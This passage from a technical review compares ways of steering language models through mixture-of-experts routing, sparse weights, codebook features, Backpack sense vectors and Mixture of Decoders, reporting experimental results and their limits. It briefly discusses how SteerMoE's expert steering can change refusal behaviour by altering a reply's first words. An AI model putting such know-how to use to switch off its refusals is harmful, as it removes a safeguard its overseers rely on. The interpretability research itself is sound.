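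Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, examined how much of an effect comes from selecting an expert and how much from its weight. They built on Ye and colleagues' finding that sequences of experts can have clearer meanings than single experts. For a concept such as religion, they ran words like "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3 and recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then added a fixed amount, usually 8, to that expert's score in each of 16 middle layers.

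In a separate experiment, Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weights directly. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the religion experts didn't make religious words more likely. At 0.42, about the normal weight of a top-ranked expert, these words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model. Random experts had no such effect at any weight. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size. On a second list of religious words, however, the increase at 0.42 wasn't statistically significant.

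An expert's entry into the selection may thus matter less than the top-k rule suggests, at least when the expert enters with a low weight. The bigger problem may be that strong steering combines trained experts in proportions that rarely occur in normal use. Adding 8 to an expert's score raised its weight to about 0.96. In OLMoE, which doesn't rescale the weights of selected experts, the same addition raised their total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. When the researchers kept this total at its normal level, the unsteered model assigned the steered text a higher probability, though still far lower than that of normal text.

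### Next-word probabilities and written text

Athmaram and colleagues also show that a large relative increase in the probability of certain words can leave the text almost unchanged. They built the religion path from Chinese words and measured English ones, so the model couldn't score higher just by repeating the words used to build it. Over 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the probability of religious words was about seven times as high as with random experts. But it was only 0.8%, and steering had little effect on what the model wrote. Steering towards money made money words 3.6 times as probable as with random experts, but their share of the text stayed near 1%.

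Steering the format worked better. In Python code, a colon after a variable name usually introduces a type such as "int". The researchers routed these colons to the experts that Qwen3 uses for colons in clock times. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters in the continuations, compared with 2% for random experts. But most of the published examples are long strings of digits, such as "188108824081", rather than times of day.

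The researchers suggest that formats sustain themselves because once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely even without steering. Steering only the first four tokens brought digits to 60% of the text, so most of the effect didn't require continued steering. A religious word in a neutral sentence doesn't influence the next word as strongly.

This may also help explain why SteerMoE could change refusals. A reply that begins with "I'm sorry" will usually continue as a refusal, so steering the experts only has to change the first few words. Neither paper tests this explanation.

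Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, found a similar gap between probabilities and text when they tried to reduce stereotyping in five MoE models. They compared routing on sentences such as "The doctor carefully examined the patient" with versions that added a word like "female". They gave each expert a sensitivity φ based on how much its use changed, and then lowered its router score z:

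z′ = z − λφ

A larger λ penalises sensitive experts more strongly, and those with the highest φ may no longer be selected. The test of this effect uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. A model with no bias towards either kind of sentence would assign the stereotyped one a higher probability in 50% of pairs.

Routing changed with the demographic words in all five models, but the intervention had no significant effect on this preference in Mixtral, Qwen1.5 or Qwen3. DeepSeekMoE's preference fell from 53.7% to 51.7%, a change that wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. In OLMoE, it fell from 67.9% to 63.5%, but accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell from 25.0% to 18.7%. None of the tests on text generated by OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE found a significant change, including one with about 10,000 continuations per model.

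### Predicting which experts will work

Lee and Choi also tested whether their choice of experts mattered in OLMoE. The intended choice lowered the preference for stereotypes by 4.4 points and the TruthfulQA score by 6.3. Random sensitivities lowered them by 5.3 and 2.7 points. Reversing the sensitivities, so that the experts least affected by demographic words got the largest penalty, lowered them by 6.7 and 1.3. Both alternatives therefore reduced the preference for stereotypes more than the intended choice did, with less loss on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that any disturbance can make the model's preferences noisier, which by itself moves a stereotype score of 68% towards 50%.

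In DeepSeekMoE, choosing experts by sensitivity worked better than choosing them at random, so sensitivity may have some value there. But in OLMoE, knowing which experts respond to a topic didn't help in choosing which to change. Selecting SAE features by their activity has the same weakness. Lee and Choi suggest that stereotyping involves many experts that also hold general knowledge, whereas refusals may depend on a smaller group.

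Athmaram and colleagues tried steering a model towards nine concepts. Religion and money had strong effects on the next word, and law had a weak one. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Pushing the model towards nature made words about nature less likely and religious words more likely. The researchers couldn't predict which concepts would work, and neither the frequency nor the distinctiveness of a concept's words explained the differences.

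Results also varied between models. The probability of religious words, relative to random experts, was 7.1 times as high in Qwen3, 3.2 times in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These are large failures on the fourth test, although the researchers changed only one expert per layer. SteerMoE may be more predictable because it changes many experts and chooses them using examples of the behaviour, but Fayyaz and colleagues tested only two kinds of behaviour.

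### Steering single-neuron experts

The small model of Ternovtsii and Bilak comes closest to the ideal of one expert per concept, although most of its experts are still polysemantic. Its router represents each token as a position in a space of 64 dimensions and each expert as a point in the same space, called its centre. Experts whose centres lie in nearly the same direction as the token's position score highest. To steer, the researchers move the position p towards an expert's centre c and rescale the result to length 1:

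p′ = (p + λc) / ‖p + λc‖

With λ = 1, steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. The probability rose for 98% of the prompts, which included unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". For place words, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts, and the probability rose for 90% of them.

The researchers also searched automatically for experts in six other categories, using the words each expert's output direction promotes. Steering raised the probability of the intended words in all six, so these labels predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The effects ranged from 3% for social words such as "family" and "team" to 71% for emotions, with military, legal and scientific words at 18–20%.

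Relative increases like these can make a small effect look large. On prompts that already favoured time words, Ternovtsii and Bilak raised the probability of those words from 17% to 49%, a substantial change but a relative increase of only 191%. A rise from 0.1% to 0.42% would be a 320% increase but would hardly ever change the text. Ternovtsii and Bilak also measured only the next word, and the experiments by Athmaram and colleagues show why that isn't enough.

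An earlier study, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), did steer written text with a similar method. In a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer, adding an expert's centre to the input of the model's layers made it write about subjects such as climate change or foreign politics. These examples were hand-picked, and many other experts had no such clear effect.

Blocking experts was less reliable than pushing towards them, since it had almost no effect for two of the four categories described earlier. Athmaram and colleagues also found no reliable selective effect when they removed a single expert that Qwen3's router naturally selects for religion or clock times.

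This kind of control also works with an ordinary router. Ternovtsii and Bilak obtained large effects with one by adding a constant to a single expert's score. The unusual router's 64-dimensional space makes experts easier to find, because researchers can compare their positions without running test prompts.

### Interference between experts

The time and place experts described earlier could interfere when the researchers pushed towards both in one layer. Suppose the token's position is (1, 0, 0), the time expert's centre is (0, 1, 0) and the place expert's is (0, 0, 1). A push towards time gives (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the time expert scores 0.71. A push towards both gives (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so the time expert's score falls to 0.58.

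The combined push can also rank an unintended expert above the two the researcher wanted. For example, an expert whose centre is (0, 0.71, 0.71) scores 0.50 after the push towards time and 0.82 after the push towards both.

Pushes in different layers don't compete in this way. When Ternovtsii and Bilak combined the time expert with a number expert three layers later, the gain for time words fell only from 567% to 513%, and the gain for number words from 19% to 18%. They recommend choosing experts in different layers to control several things at once. This may not always be possible, since the best experts for different purposes could be in the same layer.

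SteerMoE avoids the interference that occurs when several steering vectors are added to the same activation space, but the experts it forces on still compete for slots and routing weight. In gpt-oss-120b, forcing four experts on in one layer fills every slot, so the router can't select any others there. Switching experts off leaves more room to combine interventions, because the router can still select from the remaining experts.

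### The missing comparison with SAE features

None of these studies steers the same model with both its experts and SAE features. Ternovtsii and Bilak correctly argue that their experts avoid the reconstruction error of SAEs, but they didn't compare them with an SAE. Their model is also very small and trained only on Wikipedia articles, so its results can't be compared with those from Gemma or Llama. Park and colleagues did test both approaches, but on different models and for deleting knowledge.

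Existing results suggest that whether the router or SAE features give better control may depend on the task. Amplifying an SAE feature can fill a model's answers with a topic, as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed. The topic paths in Qwen3 hardly changed the text, so they would probably score close to zero in AxBench. SteerMoE steered a general tendency, such as following a document, more successfully, but no comparable SAE result is available for the same models.

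Researchers could already run a fair comparison of SAE steering and router steering. Lasy and colleagues used SAEs for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, which are among the six models that Fayyaz and colleagues steered through the router. Researchers could use each method to raise the refusal rate of either model by the same amount, then compare the side effects.

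## Sparse weights, codebooks and replaced layers

The argument that a model's own working parts should make better controls applies equally to experts, single connections between neurons, a fixed list of vectors, and separate vectors for each word. Researchers have built language models around each of these. If edits to the other three kinds of model work as well as edits to experts, then control doesn't depend on expert structure.

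### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in these models reads from only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, instead of all of them as in an ordinary model. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training favours concentrating it in fewer.

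To measure how compactly the models worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each involve a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other single values, that could do the task alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation (mean ablation). An algorithm learned which parts to keep by balancing accuracy on the task against the number of parts. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

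At the same task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues did the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks, which is a stronger result than showing that a strong clamp can change an answer.

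The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

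Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average should fall as a nested list gets longer, and the model did start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect. The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability. These experiments changed the input rather than the model, but they come closer to passing the fourth test, prediction, than most of the steering results.

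A small circuit can still share its parts with other tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections. Switching off one of these components to change how the model closes brackets could also affect whatever the other connections do. Gao and colleagues found that some of the quotation circuit's parts had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others didn't. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other work.

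A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It tests an automated method of explaining single weights on the coding model, on a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and on the small dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models was interpretable, far more than in the dense ones. A circuit for one task can't predict the side effects of changing a weight, but knowing what the weight does across all kinds of text would help. However, steering with SAE features has shown that a good explanation doesn't guarantee good control.

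Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, not scattered ones. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

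The tasks are also much simpler than the behaviours people want to control. When leogao (2025) announced the work on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models will probably be extremely large.

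### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to edit a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers and connected the two with "bridges". Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

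To make an edit, the researchers choose a channel (one number in the sparse model's residual stream) that seems to represent something meaningful. They measure its value on two matching prompts, such as one with a double quotation mark and one with a single mark. They then change the dense model's activation by

change = α × (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × d

where d is the channel's direction in the decoder, and α goes from 0 for no edit to 1 for the full difference.

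This has the same form as clamping an SAE feature, and Gao and colleagues note that a bridge can be seen as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. The dense model therefore still doesn't compute in the units being edited. But bridge training has an advantage over ordinary SAE training because it includes runs that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises final predictions that differ from the dense model's. So the decoder directions have to have the right effect on the dense model's later layers as well as reconstruct its activations.

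The researchers edited two channels in a dense model with four layers. The first represents the type of quotation mark, and changing it steeply increased the probability of a single mark after a string that had opened with a double one. The second indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, as lines beginning with "while" do. Setting this channel in the line "return True" to its value in "while True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first edit.

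These edits suggest that some of the sparse model's units correspond to something the dense model uses. The researchers chose both channels by hand after ablations had shown that they mattered, and they measured the probability of one token. The method also needs a matching prompt to supply the new value. Such a prompt is easy to write for quotation marks, but it is less clear what it would be for a broad tendency such as honesty.

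### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes an earlier approach that limits the activations instead of the weights. It inserts a list of learned vectors, called codes, after the attention heads or feed-forward parts of a trained model, and replaces each activation there with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. A code is either in the sum or not, so it has no strength to adjust.

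The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model so that it could adapt to this restriction. In preliminary experiments, they had kept the model fixed and trained only the codes to reconstruct its activations, much as one trains an SAE, and those models performed considerably worse. This supports building the parts into the model, since the same kind of restriction did less damage when the model could adjust to it.

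The codebooks still made prediction considerably worse. In a model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, using eight codes per attention head raised the prediction loss from 2.41 to 2.74. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks worsened prediction about as much as making the model 60% smaller. With 64 codes per head, the loss was only 2.55, but each code then presumably accounts for less of the activation.

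The clearest test of control used artificial data with known rules, so the researchers could say in advance what an edit should do. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of 100 possible states, each of which could be followed by ten others. They found codes that were active for one state and replaced them with another state's codes in every feed-forward layer. The model's predictions then shifted almost entirely to states that could follow the second one. But this model could use only one code from each codebook at a time, and 64% of the steps in the sequences it generated were valid, compared with 97% without codebooks.

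For ordinary language, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and kept those with a recognisable topic. They then switched these codes on at every token as the model generated text. In one version, the topic code replaced the least similar code in each relevant attention head. In the other, it replaced all eight codes in the head.

| Topic | Unsteered | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
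|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

*Share of generated texts that mention the topic, in per cent (Tamkin and colleagues)*

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, replacing one code was enough to bring seven topics into 65–100% of the texts. The topic often appeared only after several words, where it fitted the story. These results look better than those for the topic paths in Qwen3, which barely changed what the model wrote. But the percentages come from a word-based classifier, so they don't measure fluency or other abilities. Replacing all eight codes also discards everything else that the attention head would have passed on. The researchers tested topics for which they had already found a code, much as Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAE features they had selected.

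### Backpack language models

A Backpack model makes the effect of an edit easier to calculate. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 "sense vectors", which stay the same in every context. A separate transformer reads the text and assigns a weight to each sense of each word. The score of a possible next word w is

score of w = sum of α × (s · e)

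where s is a sense vector, α is its weight in this context, and e is the vector for w. The weights are never negative, and nothing comes between this sum and the final probabilities.

Suppose one sense of "nurse" has a product s · e of 3 for "she" and 1 for "he". If its weight is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the score of "she" and 0.5 to that of "he", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹, or about 2.7. Removing the sense divides the ratio by 2.7, or by only 1.2 in a sentence where the weight is 0.1. The context changes the size of the effect but not its direction, whereas the effect of an SAE feature isn't guaranteed to have the same direction in every context.

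Hewitt and colleagues used this to reduce gender bias, after noticing that sense 10 of many profession words carried a stereotype about pronouns. On simple prompts such as "My CEO said that", they measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other one, where 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 from the profession word lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the word's input vector only lowered the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. This comparison is rather weak, because every later layer still processes the edited vector and can bring the bias back. Steering in a later layer might have worked better.

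Hewitt and colleagues also changed what the model associates with a word. For "MacBook", they removed the part of each sense vector that pointed towards "Apple" and added a corresponding amount of "HP". The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook by describing HP's computers. A similar edit made the model associate the American football player Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. They present these as examples and didn't measure how often such edits succeed.

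"Backpack Language Models" tested steering by topic by temporarily strengthening the Backpack's senses related to one of 17 topics and generating 500 texts per topic at each of several strengths. Control was at least as strong as with PPLM, a slower method that adjusts an ordinary transformer's activations while it writes. But the unmodified transformer scored better on text quality than the unmodified Backpack.

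A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text as well overall as a transformer with 124 million. It did better on a test of long-range context and worse on a test of grammar (76.3% compared with 81.9%). The extra parameters are almost all in the sense vectors, because the part that assigns the weights is a transformer with 124 million parameters. Editing a sense vector doesn't change that transformer. A behaviour such as refusal, which depends on the meaning of a whole request, may have no sense vector that a developer could usefully change.

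The method also works best when a token has a meaning of its own, and Hewitt and colleagues mention word fragments as a difficulty. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the design to Chinese characters. Hewitt and colleagues could not train larger models and call it fundamentally uncertain whether larger Backpacks would remain competitive.

### Multilinear mixtures of experts

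The experts in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, whose steering of GPT-2 came up earlier, were mainly designed for image models. The layer can use a large number of experts because it never stores their weights separately. In one version, each expert is a different mixture of the same R building blocks:

expert n = qₙ₁B₁ + qₙ₂B₂ + … + qₙ_R B_R

Each block B reads along one direction and writes along another. 256 separate experts that each turn 768 numbers into 1,000 would need about 197 million weights. If the experts share 500 blocks instead, the layer needs about 1 million. The layer combines its experts smoothly instead of picking a fixed number, and the researchers didn't need load balancing.

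The experts share blocks, but each has its own list of coefficients qₙ. Unlike in Monet, where experts share halves, a developer can therefore change one expert without changing the others, as long as she does not change the blocks.

When an image model was fine-tuned with 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts handled only one class of image or a group of related classes. This fits the claim that having more parts makes each one more specialised, at least when the task is to sort images into known classes.

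They then edited a classifier for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes. They found combinations of experts whose output was biased for particular demographic groups, and reduced the bias by correcting the output for those combinations by hand. This is more targeted than switching an expert off, because the correction applies only when several experts are active together. The classifier is an easier case than a language model, because the experts were in the final layer, where no later layer could change the effect of the edit, and because it gives one answer instead of writing a text in which each word affects the next.

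### Mixture of Decoders

The designs described so far constrain the model during training or fine-tuning. Mixture of Decoders is a borderline case. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) train a layer of experts to imitate one feed-forward layer of a finished dense model. The new layer is sparse by structure but, like an SAE, is fitted after the original model has been trained.

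The usual method of this kind is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. With 32 active features, its output is a sum of only 32 fixed vectors, which is too restrictive to imitate the layer well. Mixture of Decoders instead computes an ordinary dense output v and lets each expert rescale it. If cₙ is expert n's list of multipliers and aₙ is its weight, the layer's output is

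y = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) × v

where the multiplication is number by number, and only a few of the weights are nonzero. Suppose v is (4, −2), two experts have multipliers (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined multiplier is (0.9, 0.8), so the layer adds (3.6, −1.6) to the residual stream.

An expert needs only one list of multipliers, so a single layer can have tens of thousands of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the largest model tested, the new layer had about 86,000 experts and was about eight times as large as the layer it replaced.

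Oldfield and colleagues trained 60 replacement layers for four models, and another 48 at other depths. Mixture of Decoders increased the models' prediction loss less than transcoders did at every level of sparsity. Its loss hardly depended on how many experts were active, whereas transcoders got worse as they became sparser. With the fewest active units, its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders.

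However, the number of active experts is a poor measure of how much of the computation the experts explain. The output v comes from a dense network of the same size as the original. If one expert were always active with a weight of 1 and all its multipliers were 1, the layer could copy the original perfectly without separating any concepts. The trained layers did develop a shared expert that performed a common transformation, although some of the other experts detected topics in news articles about as well as transcoder features did. Still, good fidelity with few active experts is weaker evidence of a clean decomposition than the same result would be for a transcoder.

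Steering also works differently. Turning up a transcoder feature adds the same vector d at every token, while turning up an expert adds

λ × cₙ × v

which depends on v. In the example, turning up the second expert with λ = 1 adds (2, −4). At a token where v is (−1, 3), it adds (−0.5, 6), which points in nearly the opposite direction. The expert amplifies whatever the layer was already writing, so a label for the expert may not predict which way the output will change.

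For the steering comparison, the researchers turned up the first 100 experts or features of each layer, one at a time, with λ = 100. For each one, the model wrote ten short texts beginning "Let's talk about", and two language models rated how fluent the texts were and how clearly they shared a theme. Mixture of Decoders and the SAE-like layers scored similarly, with a similar trade-off between the two ratings, so better fidelity did not clearly improve steering.

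This comparison is limited because the judges looked for any shared theme, not one that the researchers had predicted from when the expert was active. The same value of λ may also steer an expert and a feature with different strength, because it multiplies different things. Oldfield and colleagues say they meant the test to show only that the experts affect the output predictably, not that the method competes with the best ways of controlling a model.

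### Where the cheaper designs leave the model unconstrained

Some designs need less compute partly because they constrain less of the model. Weight sparsity constrains nearly every connection and takes at least a hundred times as much compute. A Backpack needs only 37% more parameters than a comparable transformer, but an ordinary transformer still computes the weights on its sense vectors. The codebook model used for topic steering restricted only the attention heads, and Mixture of Decoders replaces one layer while keeping a dense network inside it. The unconstrained parts can carry the same information by another route, so a behaviour may survive an edit to the constrained parts.

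The models are also small. The codebook and Backpack language models have at most 410 million parameters, and Mixture of Decoders reached 3 billion only because its developers could start from an existing model. The main practical advantage of experts is that many large models already have them. For example, SteerMoE changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, which was not designed to be interpretable.

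Most of the edits involved a topic, a pronoun, a brand name or a punctuation mark, so researchers could check the result by counting words or comparing the probabilities of two tokens. Such checks can't detect the kind of damage found in Phi-3 Mini, whose exam and mathematics scores fell under steering. They also don't show whether these designs could control refusal or honesty, which are harder to locate in a particular word or code.

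Within this narrow range, expert structure wasn't necessary for control. Edits were most predictable when researchers knew everything that happened between the edited part and the output. In a Backpack, only a simple sum separates the two, in the CelebA classifier no layers remain, and in the artificial sequences the rules are known. Researchers don't have this knowledge for small experts deep inside a large transformer, however clear the experts' labels are.

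Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights, partly because a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use every weight on every token. It could therefore have more nonzero weights in total before unrelated computations start to overlap, which might recover some of the lost ability.
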